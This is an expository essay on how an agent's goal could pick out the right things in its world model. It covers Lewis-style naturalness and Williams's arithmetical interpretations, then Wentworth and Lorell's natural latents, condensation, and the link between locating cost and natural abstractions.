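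If the examples are few, a short definition can match all of them without picking out an ordinary kind. Take a program that scrambles the description of a region with a number called a seed, then returns yes or no in a way that looks random. Each seed gives a different definition. Suppose the designers have tagged 1,000 regions as containing a person or not. The chance that a given seed matches every tag is 1 in 2^1000, but there are 2^1010 seeds of 1,010 bits, so about a thousand of them should match. With the scrambling program included, one of these definitions might take 2,000 bits, which is 50 times shorter than the definition of "person". It would give random-looking answers about every region except the examples.

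More examples solve this problem. If defining "person" takes 100,000 bits, fewer than 2^100,001 definitions are as short or shorter. A definition that is wrong in more than 7% of cases has less than a 1 in 2^104,000 chance of matching the tags on a million randomly chosen cases. The shortest definition that fits all the tags is therefore almost certainly right at least 93% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the designers need about ten examples per bit of the definition for this accuracy.

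This guarantee only covers future cases that resemble the examples, and an agent that makes new things will change what those cases are like. It might have seen a million people and no heated mannequins, so a definition of "person" that also fits heated mannequins would have passed every test. The agent might then build a factory that makes them.

### An interpretation made of numbers

Williams (2007) attacks Lewis's rule from another direction in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, the paper Hawthorne was commenting on. The paper examines theories on which words get their meanings from the best overall interpretation of a language. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, describes Williams's rival interpretation, which interprets ordinary language in terms of arithmetic.

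It relies on a standard construction in logic, due to Leon Henkin. We start with a list of sentences stating everything a community believes. We add a name for each thing that must exist if the sentences are true, and number the names. Then we go through every possible sentence in a fixed order, adding each one unless it contradicts the list so far. By the end, the list contains either "name 7 is a cat" or "name 7 is not a cat", and likewise for every other name and word. We then let "cat" refer to all the numbers n for which "name n is a cat" is on the list. If we do the same for every other word, all words refer to numbers and everything the community believes is true.

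This interpretation can be short to specify. It needs one description of the construction, one copy of the community's beliefs, and a few bits to identify each word. An interpretation in terms of particles needs a separate, long definition for each word, such as "cat" or "pencil", although these definitions can share parts. If they are long enough, the arithmetical interpretation is shorter overall. Williams argued that there could be worlds much like ours in which it is the best interpretation. He called them Pythagorean worlds, after the ancient Greek school that held that everything is number.

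The locating-cost rule mostly avoids this. A locator has to return something in the world model, and the number 7 isn't in it. Tags also attach to particular regions, so an interpretation that makes "cat" refer to something else would not fit the tags. An agent whose goal is a page of text, with no examples, has less protection against such interpretations. It could list the stars in the order they formed, as in Hutter's list, and use the seventh in place of the number 7. "Cat" would then refer to certain stars, and every sentence about cats in the text could still be true.

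### Should meaning depend on naturalness at all?

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that people have misread Lewis. In *Against magnetism* (2014), he argues that "there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed the view" and that Lewis's real account of language gives good reasons to reject it. Brian Weatherson also disputes the usual reading, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Lewis's 1984 paper gives them some support. In it, he says it would be better to start with thoughts and then move on to language, but he goes along with Putnam's way of putting the problem. Dorr and Hawthorne call the theory about words a toy version and say that naturalness mattered to Lewis mainly in his theory of what thoughts are about.

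Schwarz's doubts about the theory itself matter to an agent trying to interpret its goal, though what Lewis believed does not. In a later blog post, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz writes that the theory gives sensible results only for languages that can express a great deal, and only if the meanings of words like "and" and "all" are already fixed. An earlier draft, Schwarz (2006), *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, contrasts tigers with animals that look like tigers from a distance. If some villagers shout "tiger" at any animal that looks like one from a distance, because they need to know when to run, then that is what their word means, even if tigers are a more natural kind. An agent that took the word to mean only tigers would sound the alarm too rarely.

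This is a strong objection to the claim that naturalness helps determine what a word means, but a much weaker one to the claim that naturalness is evidence of what a speaker meant. If people mostly talk about kinds with short definitions, an agent that has seen only a few uses of a word should expect it to refer to such a kind, and should change its mind when it hears the villagers shout the word at a large striped dog. David Chalmers makes a similar distinction in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. He finds the general idea interesting but sees little reason to believe the versions on which meaning depends on facts about the world that are largely independent of how we think.

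But then it matters whose vocabulary we use to measure the length of a definition. People don't think in terms of particles, so the length of a kind's definition in microphysics is a poor guide to whether they are likely to talk about that kind.

### Other ways to rank kinds

One reply to Hawthorne and Williams is to stop measuring every definition in the vocabulary of microphysics. Williams's 2011 paper discusses three ways to do this. Macronaturalism treats some large-scale properties as basic, alongside mass and charge. Comparative naturalism treats the fact that some properties are more natural than others as basic, rather than deriving it from the length of definitions. Parochial eligibility measures definitions in a vocabulary closer to our own. All three would make "person" more natural, or its definition much shorter, than it is in microphysics.

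A rule that builds definitions from terms like "cell" and "animal" needs someone to supply those terms. Dorr and Hawthorne note that treating all the sciences as equally good guides to the basic properties fits badly with Lewis's claim that basic properties are independent of one another, since facts about cells are not independent of facts about atoms. The problem is worse for an agent whose world model has no labels for everyday things, because the rule then assumes that the agent has already solved the problem the rule was meant to solve.

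Another reply is to rank properties by something other than length. Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven claims that Lewis and his followers make about natural properties, such as that they are short to define, easy to refer to and shared by things that resemble one another. They don't take a side on whether any one ranking could satisfy all eleven, but they find many conflicts. Suppose three objects are each extremely different from the other two. Any property is either shared by at least two of them or lacked by at least two, so either the property or its negation applies to two extremely different things. "Not a diamond" is only one word longer than "a diamond", but it covers shoes, galaxies and electrons, so the two are almost equally natural if ranked by length and far apart if ranked by resemblance.

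Resemblance handles the person-or-air example well, since a person and a body of air are very different. Lewis once suggested that a property is less natural if its members differ greatly from one another or if non-members are mixed in among them. But judging kinds by resemblance alone also gives odd results. The kind whose members are most alike is "exactly like this diamond, atom for atom", which excludes nearly every other diamond and would take an enormous number of bits to define. There is also no single scale of resemblance. Dorr and Hawthorne ask whether Bill Clinton is more similar to Albert Einstein than to Fred Astaire, and doubt that the question has a definite answer.

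A third option, besides stipulating a larger vocabulary or changing the measure, is to let the agent build its own vocabulary from concepts that help it predict. An agent that predicted the behavior of animals one particle at a time would use far more computation than it needs to, so a shortcut such as "cell" is worth storing if it helps with enough predictions. Definitions can then refer to the stored shortcut in a few bits. If 95,000 of the 100,000 bits in the definition of "person" describe things the agent already has names for, only about 5,000 bits remain, and the agent would need 50,000 examples instead of a million. Which names an agent would store, and whether they would match ours, depends on what it finds useful to predict, so we can't settle either question by counting bits from microphysics.

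## What makes an abstraction natural?

An agent that stores shortcuts for prediction will use some of them far more often than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general account of which ones. He thinks an abstraction usually summarizes whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away from it. For example, Earth's orbit depends on the Sun's mass, position and velocity, and hardly at all on how the Sun's roughly 10^57 protons and neutrons are arranged. Anyone predicting the orbit can replace all those particles with seven numbers.

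The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the information relevant far away from a system usually takes far fewer numbers to describe than the system itself. It also holds that these short summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. This account comes from *Natural Abstraction*, a page on LessWrong, a forum that has published much of this work.

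A line of people passing along a message of two random bits shows why so little information survives many steps. Each person hears only the one before. Everyone repeats the first bit correctly but gets the second bit wrong one time in ten. The message carries 1.53 bits of information about the original after one step and 1.01 after ten. This information can never increase along the line, so it eventually levels off, and by then almost all that remains is what every step preserves. Wentworth's telephone theorem states this in general, and *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) supplied a formal proof.

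Information can also last because it is stored in many places. You can tell the color of a bicycle from almost any small patch of its frame, so two people who have seen different patches will still agree on the color. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that language depends on this kind of agreement, because children learn new words from a handful of examples. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 32 candidates, so a child who learns "dog" from five must have already narrowed down the possible meanings. This doesn't show that the structure of the world narrowed them, because children also have similar brains, which might be enough to explain why they agree.

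### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell turned the idea into two conditions on probabilities. For a sealed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, let X1 list the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of the gas, and let X2 do the same for another chunk not too close to the first. Temperature is the latent here, meaning a variable in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly but that explains what it does observe.

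Mediation means that the parts of a system are independent once you know the latent. For example, if you don't know the temperature, finding fast molecules in one part makes fast molecules in another more likely. Once you know the temperature, observing the first part gives you no more information about the second.

Redundancy requires that you can work out the latent from any one part alone. The function that does this is called a decoder. For the gas, the decoder averages the energy of the molecules in a chunk and gives nearly the same temperature whichever chunk you choose.

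A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy over the chosen parts. Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A complete record of the first chunk is a mediator, because once you have it, looking at the first chunk again tells you nothing new about the second. But the record isn't redundant, because you can't work it out from the second chunk. A constant, such as the number 7, is trivially redundant but explains none of the dependence between the chunks. A natural latent therefore includes everything the parts share, because it is a mediator, and nothing else, because it is redundant.

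Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theory measures the errors in bits. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits of uncertainty about its value, which is one bit for a fair coin flip. For two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information that remains between them once you know the latent. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in the latent once you know one part. Wentworth and Lorell define the mediation error as a distance between probability distributions, and *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* explains why the two definitions are equivalent.

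A small redundancy error means that a decoder is usually right, which an earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, left open. If the decoder always guesses the most likely value, its chance of being wrong is at most half the redundancy error in bits, so a redundancy error of 0.058 bits means a wrong guess at most 2.9% of the time.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

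The central theorem is that if M mediates between the parts (they are independent given M) and R is redundant across them (each part alone determines R), then M determines R. Suppose it didn't, so that R could be either "hot" or "cold" given M. Then the first part could decode to "hot" and the second to "cold", and because the parts are independent given M, both could happen at once. But R is redundant, so the two parts always decode to the same value, which is a contradiction.

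The approximate version is an inequality, where H(R|M) is the entropy that R still has once you know M, and I(X1;X2|M) is the mediation error:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

To derive the theorem, consider someone who knows M but is still unsure about R. If they then learn X1, at most H(R|X1) bits of that uncertainty remain. Given M, X1 provides I(X1;X2|M) bits about X2. Because X2 nearly determines R, X1 provides at most H(R|X2) bits more than that about R. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem in a similar way.

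A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because any other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. For example, whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant across the chunks, and you can work it out from the temperature. A natural latent is unique up to relabeling. If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, as the temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

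Wentworth and Lorell use these results to explain why different minds might converge. A system that has to predict some things from others but can pass along only a limited amount of information will tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that has to reason well whichever part it sees will tend to track the largest redundant variable. They offer this as an intuition, not as a theorem about any actual agent.

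### Translating between two agents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but explain them with different latents. Each latent only has to mediate between X1 and X2. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator determines it, so it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents give this guarantee. Bob could use X1 as his latent, since X1 mediates between itself and X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. He could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

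De Blanc's agent had to keep a region at a certain temperature, and then replaced classical physics with a quantum model. If temperature is a natural latent and the quantum model explains everything that X1 and X2 share, the quantum model is sure to contain temperature. X1 and X2 must be things that both models predict, such as long series of readings from two thermometers. They can't be lists of atoms' positions, because the quantum model may have no such lists.

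The guarantee holds even if Bob has never calculated the temperature. If he memorizes the state of every molecule in a chunk, his latent determines the temperature, but nothing in his model need be labeled "temperature". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

### Two batches of coin flips

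In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the batches.

The median of the first batch is approximately redundant. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch usually does too, unless the bias is so close to one half that the batches might disagree. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only for the 6% of biases within 0.03 of one half, where the uncertainty is about one bit.

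The mediation error is zero. If we use a redundancy error of 0.058 bits for both batches, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because the error for the first batch is zero. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

The example illustrates the theorem, but neither variable is close to being a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them, so its mediation error is almost 3 bits. The exact bias fails redundancy because no finite number of flips can determine a real number. A compromise is to estimate the bias from the first batch and round it to one of ten equal intervals, which gives a redundancy error of about 0.44 bits and a mediation error of about 1 bit.

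### When the theory does not apply

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each part alone always determines the value of some shared quantity, and the parts are independent given that value. Suppose two sensors each report a random bit and agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the latent is a constant, the mediation error is 0.53 bits. If the latent is the first sensor's report, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, because the second sensor's report doesn't fully determine the first. Even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent, unless the parts are independent.

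Someone also has to choose the parts, and the theory has no rule for doing so. If two cylinders of gas share a movable wall, their pressures become equal, but their temperatures may not. The natural latent is temperature and pressure together if the parts are chunks of gas from the same cylinder, but pressure alone if the parts are the two cylinders. If the chunks are too close together, molecules near the boundary affect each other in ways that temperature doesn't explain, and the mediation error grows. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some way of dividing up what they observe.

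The agents must also make exactly the same predictions about the parts. The approximate theorems allow errors in the two conditions, but not in this requirement. An agent that knew the gas's history and could calculate the path of every molecule would find connections between distant chunks that temperature doesn't explain, so temperature would not be a mediator in its model. Temperature is a natural latent only for agents who can't do that calculation.

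A weaker form of redundancy requires only that you can recover the latent from all the parts but one. For example, one roll of a loaded die doesn't reveal its bias, but any 999 out of 1,000 rolls do. The error bound that Wentworth and Lorell can prove for this weaker form grows with the number of parts, so a hundredth of a bit per roll would add up to 10 bits over 1,000 rolls. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, which gives much better bounds.

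Information that the parts hold only jointly is a harder problem. Neither of two random bits alone shows whether they match, and no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Looking at larger parts helps with the dog, because any piece of tissue that contains DNA is enough to tell, but it doesn't help with a precisely built machine whose state depends on how all its components fit together.

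A possible compromise is to require that any random 2% of the atoms be enough to recognize the dog, but then the theorem would no longer hold. The theorem depends on reading the latent from one part while knowing nothing about the others. The weaker rule would allow codes that split up a message so that any 2% of the pieces are enough to recover it, but a single piece gives no information about it.

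### The 2023 critique

When Jenner and colleagues reviewed Wentworth's research in March 2023, they distinguished the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that the mathematics of redundant information describes those abstractions well. The first could be true even if the second is false. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and that his results didn't address how a mind encodes an abstraction. They also doubted that developing theory was a good way to find out whether minds converge, and worried that nobody had run a major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced the project.

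Wentworth mostly accepted the point about theoretical support. He had assumed that a few numbers are enough to describe a constraint that ties distant parts together, and he conceded that this may not be true in general.

Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell developed later that year, address part of the critique. The theorems hold for finite systems, have short proofs and account for approximation errors, which the earlier work handled poorly.

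A latent can be natural and still take an enormous number of bits to describe. The genome that dogs have in common is a natural latent over large groups of dogs, and it is about 2.4 billion letters long. The theorems identify a latent only up to relabeling, so they don't determine how an agent encodes it. An agent could store temperature in a scrambled code in which 20°C and 21°C look nothing alike, and its latent would still be equivalent to a thermometer reading. That would make it harder to point the agent at a goal such as "keep the room near 20°C". The theorems also can't show how often real minds meet their conditions, because they concern only what any two models must have in common if they meet them.

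### Must the parts determine the latent exactly?

The theory has two versions of redundancy. The stricter version requires each part to determine the latent, which is then called deterministic. The looser version requires only that once you have seen one part, the other gives you no further information about the latent, even if you are still unsure of its value. A latent that satisfies this version is called stochastic.

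*$500 Bounty Problem* illustrates the difference with a coin whose label gives its true bias. Someone tosses it 200 times, then another 200. You can estimate the label equally well from either batch, but neither determines it. The example doesn't meet even the looser condition very closely, because a second batch of the same size halves the variance of your estimate. This adds about half a bit of information about the label, however large the batches are.

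Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. A reader of their work illustrated this with a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose bumps. Suppose both change at about the same temperature. You can't tell the exact temperature from the mirror, but you can tell which side of that threshold it is on. That one bit is a deterministic natural latent over the mirror and your skin.

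In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step, which Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper doesn't depend on the conjecture because it uses the deterministic conditions from the start.

Lorell published a different proof in August 2026. He had spent about a month getting AI models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher, who had independently stated the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof covers that version too. The theorem is that for any stochastic latent over two parts, there is a deterministic one whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's.

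The conjecture has therefore held up, but its usefulness depends on the size of the multiple. The failed proof gave a multiple of 9, the new proof gave 1,771, and other contributors have since reduced that to 96. With a multiple of 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 1 bit only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.01 bits. The bias of a coin has half a bit of error for each batch, far above that limit. The true multiple is at least 1.948, and numerical experiments suggest that it is about 2, which would make the theorem useful in many more cases.

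### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with systems that have several layers of shared structure. *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's paper, explains that Claude Shannon's information theory is about how to encode information when you will need all of it. Eisenstat considers an agent that will need only some of the information later and doesn't know which. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the agent's task to using a library's card catalogue to find which books to fetch in a given situation.

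Suppose you have to store descriptions of three dogs, two poodles and a beagle. Each description includes 100 bits that are true of all dogs. The poodles share another 20 bits about their breed, and each has 10 bits of its own. The beagle has 30 bits of its own. You could put everything in one file, or write a complete file for each dog. Or you could write one file for dogs in general, another for poodles, and a short one for each individual. The table shows how many bits you have to read to reconstruct different groups.

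| Dogs to reconstruct | One file | A complete file per dog | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poodle | 170 | 130 | 130 |
| Both poodles | 170 | 260 | 140 |
| The beagle | 170 | 130 | 130 |
| All three | 170 | 390 | 170 |

Only the shared files reach the minimum in every row. Eisenstat calls an arrangement like this a perfect condensation. Formally, each subset of the observed variables can have its own latent. The score for a subset is the total entropy of all the latents needed to reconstruct it, not counting information already in the more widely shared latents. In a perfect condensation, every score equals the entropy of the subset itself. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives two conditions for this. Each latent must be determined by any single variable it covers, and the latents must be independent except for what the more widely shared ones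 explain.

These three dogs have no natural latent. Redundancy limits a latent to the 100 bits that appear in all three descriptions, but the two poodles share another 20 bits, which those 100 don't explain. Adding the 20 bits breaks redundancy, because you can't learn them from the beagle. Condensation keeps both the 100 bits and the 20 bits, in separate layers.

*Elementary Condensation* shows that in any two perfect condensations of the same data, each latent together with all the more widely shared ones above it determines its counterpart in the other. This is a little weaker than the paper's summary, that two agents who carve up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. For example, one agent's poodle file might list a poodle's features directly, while another's lists only the differences from a typical dog. The poodle files may not match, but the poodle file and the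 general dog file together contain the same information for both agents. A further theorem covers imperfect condensations, where information can leak into neighboring concepts and the agents may have to compare slightly larger groups of latents.

*A summary of Condensation* also shows how to convert one theory into the other. Any natural latent gives a condensation with one shared latent and one individual latent for each part, although the error may double. A condensation gives a natural latent in the weaker, all-but-one sense for any group of variables. It gives one in the stronger sense only if the group has no further internal structure. Agreement between natural latents is therefore a special case of agreement between condensations.

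Condensation removes the restriction to a single layer but keeps most of the other limits. The agents still have to start with the same variables and the same predictions. The method works well when you can estimate each latent precisely from one or a few observations, so it still can't recover information that the variables hold only jointly.

### A version without probabilities

Both theories concern the probabilities that an agent assigns, but the argument for natural latents also works for individual objects if Kolmogorov complexity replaces entropy. For example, two copies of a book might have different readers' notes in the margins. The text is redundant because a short program can extract it from either copy by discarding the notes. It is also a mediator because, given the text, describing both copies together takes about as many bits as describing each separately. The text is therefore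 a natural latent over the two copies, and showing this doesn't require assigning probabilities to books.

The inequality from the central theorem carries over to strings, apart from a small extra term that grows with the logarithm of the lengths involved. If m is a mediator between two strings and r is redundant across them, a short program of bounded length turns m into r. The original theorem shows only that the mediator determines the redundant variable, so the function connecting them could be a very long lookup table.

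That makes the algorithmic version better suited to comparison with the difficulty of locating something in a world model, which is also measured by program length. But a short program can take longer to run than the universe has existed, so an agent that has the mediator might still be unable to extract the text.

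## Is whatever is cheap to locate also a natural abstraction, and the reverse?

Locating cost and naturalness are separate tests of whether something stands out in a world. A natural latent has a low locating cost whenever its parts have short descriptions. The reverse doesn't hold, because a short program can find many things that nothing else in the world carries information about. The steps connecting the two theories are inferences from their definitions and theorems, not published results.

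A very small world is enough to check them: a row of 1,024 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with a model that gives the probability of every arrangement of the row. Unless stated otherwise, the cells are independent fair coin flips. The address of a cell takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. A program counts as a locator for a variable only if it returns the right value in every arrangement the model allows, because a program that ignores the row and prints "1" would still match any given cell half the time.

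### Reading the value off one part

Because of redundancy, a locator can find a natural latent by going to any one part and running that part's decoder. If finding part i takes a_i bits and its decoder takes d_i bits, then

locating cost ≤ a_i + d_i + c

where c is the length of the instructions that join the two programs. For the temperature of a gas, a_i is the address of any chunk of it, and the decoder is a short averaging program. This argument doesn't use mediation, so it applies to every redundant variable, including whether the gas is above 50°C.

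When n parts share a decoder, any of them will do, so locating one takes about log2 n fewer bits. Suppose 16 adjacent cells in the row hold copies of the same random bit. Exactly one of those cells has a position that is a multiple of 16. The row has only 64 such positions, so pointing to a copy takes 6 bits instead of the 10 needed for a full address.

Scattering the 16 copies at random hardly changes this. The lowest of 16 random positions is about 60 on average, and a number below 64 also takes 6 bits. In both arrangements the copied bit is an exact natural latent over any two of the 16 cells.

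### When the decoder is long

Some natural latents have no short decoder. Suppose we have two blocks of 10 adjacent cells, each of which has 1,024 possible patterns of 0s and 1s. We choose half of these patterns at random and call them red, and we call the other half blue. A coin flip picks a color, and each block independently gets a random pattern of that color.

The color is an exact natural latent over the two blocks, because either block determines it and the blocks are independent given the color. But a decoder has to specify which 512 of the 1,024 patterns are red. There are about 2^1019 ways to choose them, so almost every choice takes about 1,019 bits to write out. With 10 bits for the address of a block, reading the color takes about 1,029 bits, compared with 6 for the copied bit.

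Human languages work somewhat like this. A weather forecast in English and its translation into Finnish share a meaning, but no short rule connects the letters of either one to rain, so decoding each requires a dictionary and a grammar.

### Describing the latent by its role

A locator can specify the color much more briefly as "the natural latent over these two blocks," since a natural latent is unique up to relabeling. This phrase can replace a decoder if the locator also includes a general method for calculating natural latents from probabilities.

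For exact latents, the method comes from work by Peter Gács and János Körner in 1973, which *two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects to natural latents. Suppose we list the possible values of one part in one column and those of the other part in a second column, and draw a line between two values whenever they can occur together. The lines connect the values into groups. A quantity that you can work out from either part must be the same at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout each group. The name of the group is such a quantity, and it determines all the others, so it is the largest redundant variable.

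For the colored blocks, each column lists 1,024 patterns. Lines connect each pattern on the left to every pattern of the same color on the right, and to no others. The method finds two groups, red and blue, without a list of red patterns in the locator. To return the color, the program checks which group contains the first block's pattern.

A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, so if an exact one exists, it must be the name of the group. An exact one exists only if the parts are independent once you know the group. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) gives an equivalent condition, that the entropy of the group's name equals the mutual information between the parts. For the blocks, both are one bit.

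It follows that, for an exact natural latent over parts A and B,

locating cost ≤ (bits to name A and B) + c′

where c′ is the length of the program that draws the lines and finds the groups. That program is the same for every natural latent in every world, however complicated the latent or its decoder. Naming the two blocks takes about 20 bits, one starting position for each.

Nobody has worked out the smallest possible c′, but its exact size doesn't matter for a long enough code. If the blocks are 20 cells long instead of 10, a list of the red patterns takes about a million bits. Naming the blocks still takes about 20 bits, and c′ is unchanged.

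The million bits are in the world model, which has to include the coloring to get the probabilities right. A locator takes the world model as input, so those bits don't count toward the locator's length. Similarly, a model that could predict both the English forecast and the Finnish one would already contain whatever connects them. This is why an agent with a good model can locate a thing in few bits even if explaining it to someone without that model would take a book.

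### Parts that are hard to name

The bound depends on how many bits it takes to name the parts. A latent is often natural over many pairs of parts, and the locator can use whichever pair takes the fewest bits to name. If 16 copies of a bit are scattered along the row, both halves almost always contain one, since the chance that all 16 fall in the same half is about 1 in 37,000. The locator can then use "the natural latent over the left and right halves", which needs no address and so saves the 6 bits it took to find a copy. If the copies are adjacent, they usually lie within one half, so the halves have nothing in common and the locator has to name two parts of the run of copies.

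A latent can take many bits to locate if only two small parts reveal it. When you tear a blank slip of paper in two, the shape of the tear is very nearly a natural latent over the pieces, because you can read it off either edge and the pieces have little else in common beyond what you would expect of any slip of paper. A locator has to find one of the pieces to find the shape. A piece of a small ticket has about the same volume as a one-carat diamond, so its address takes about 290 bits.

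People have torn an enormous number of slips of paper, and each tear is as natural an abstraction as any other. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so in a world with many more than 2^k natural latents, most of them take at least k bits to locate. Naturalness can remove the decoder's length from the description length, but not the bits needed to specify which latent is meant.

### Probabilities

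The method of drawing lines depends on which values can occur together, so the world model has to give the joint probabilities of the parts. If the model is instead a single history with every cell filled in, each part has only one possible value, so there is one line and one group, and the method returns a constant. The universe-generating programs that Dai and Finney discussed may produce a history like this, without probabilities.

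An agent could estimate the probabilities if the situation repeated often enough. If the two colored blocks were refilled 10,000 times, every pattern would probably appear at least once in each block, and lines drawn from the observed pairs alone would separate red from blue. But a slip of paper that tears only once leaves no such record, so the agent would have to rely on what it knows about paper.

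*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops a version of natural latents for individual objects that doesn't need probabilities. In this version, redundancy means that the latent, combined with a string of details, is nearly the shortest description of each part. This makes the latent easy to locate almost by definition. Given one part, a program can recover that part's shortest description with a number of extra bits that grows only with the logarithm of the description's length. Locating the latent therefore takes at most the bits needed to locate one part, plus those extra bits and any needed because the latent's description is only nearly the shortest.

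Two agents can also disagree about the probabilities, and then the same phrase may refer to different things. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which one agent is almost certain that a channel delivers a million-bit message intact, while the other is almost certain that the channel is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^-50. In the first agent's model, the natural latent over the two ends of the channel is the whole message. In the second agent's model, the latent is empty, with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

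So "the natural latent over the two ends" locates a million bits for one agent and nothing for the other, while "the bits at the left end" locates the same thing for both. The agents could settle their disagreement by looking at both ends, because unrelated strings of that length would almost never match. But an agent that defines its goal by the natural latent before looking could end up with a goal that refers to nothing, which wouldn't happen if it used an address.

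### Unlimited computing time

A short locator can require too much computation to run. For two 10-cell blocks, the method has to check about a million pairs of patterns, which a laptop can do in a moment. A block of 300 cells has 2^300 patterns, more than the number of protons in the observable universe, and a chunk of gas has far more possible states than that.

The version without probabilities is no better. To recover a shortest description 1,000 bits long, the program stores the length and a small number that identifies which of several equally short programs to use. It then runs all 2^1000 programs of that length side by side until the right one finishes.

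For parts of any realistic size, the description by role therefore shows that the latent is cheap to locate but gives an agent no practical way to find it. An agent with limited time needs a decoder it can run, and usually has to learn one from experience. Its locating cost in practice is then closer to the first bound, address plus decoder, unless it has already stored the decoder for another purpose. Temperature is cheap to locate both in principle and in practice because its decoder is a short average. The color of the blocks is cheap to locate only for an agent that has unlimited time or has already learned the code.

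### Noise

Even slight noise breaks the method of drawing lines. Suppose one cell holds a fair random bit and another copies it, except that 1% of the time the second cell gets a fresh coin flip. Every combination of values is then possible, so all the values belong to one group and the method returns a constant. Yet the cells still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect copy. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Gács and Körner's measure of what two variables share is discontinuous. In this example, the noise reduces that measure from one bit to zero.

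A different description by role can tolerate noise. Let the total error of a latent be its mediation error plus its redundancy error for each part. A program can try every possible function of the two parts and return the one with the smallest total error. The program still has a fixed length, but it takes even longer to run.

The theorem that a mediator determines a redundant variable limits how much the program's choice can differ from the latent we want. If we apply it in both directions to two latents A and B, the uncertainty about A given B plus the uncertainty about B given A is at most the sum of their total errors. If the latent we want has a total error of 0.1 bits, the program's choice has no more than that, so the two uncertainties sum to at most 0.2 bits. Given the program's choice, exactly specifying the latent we want would then take very few extra bits on average.

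In the example with 1% noise, either cell makes a good latent, with a total error of 0.045 bits. The program rejects the constant, which has a total error of 0.955 bits. The two cells leave a combined 0.09 bits of uncertainty about each other, exactly the maximum the bound allows. As the noise increases, the constant's error falls and the cells' error rises. Once the cells disagree more than about 11% of the time, the constant has the smallest total error, so the description selects it even though it carries no information about the cells.

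*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also describes a way to build a latent without a search, by replacing each part with a random value drawn from its probabilities given the other part. The result is close to the best possible natural latent for those parts. In the colored blocks, each replacement is a random pattern of the right color, so it preserves the color and discards everything else about the block. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the two ends.

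*approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how small the errors can be for two noisy measurements that follow a joint bell curve, using the looser, stochastic version of redundancy. As the measurements become almost perfectly correlated, the best balance between the errors still leaves each at about a fifth of a bit, while the information the measurements share keeps growing, reaching about 6 bits at a correlation of 0.9999. For measurements like these, a description by role can pick out most of what two parts share, but the latent it returns is only approximately natural.

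### Cheap but found nowhere else

Something can be easy to locate without being a natural abstraction. In a row of independent coin flips, locating any cell takes at most 10 bits plus instructions. But separate parts of the row share no information, so the only natural latent over them is a constant.

Landmarks widen the gap between being easy to locate and being a natural abstraction. Suppose one cell has a mark, and the model records the mark in a position the agent already knows. "Return the bit in the marked cell" needs no address, so it is among the shortest locators in this world. But no other cell gives any information about that bit, so if the parts are the two halves of the row, only one half has information about it. A physical counterpart is the spin direction of the electron nearest the densest point in the universe. It takes few bits to specify, and most likely nothing else records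 it.

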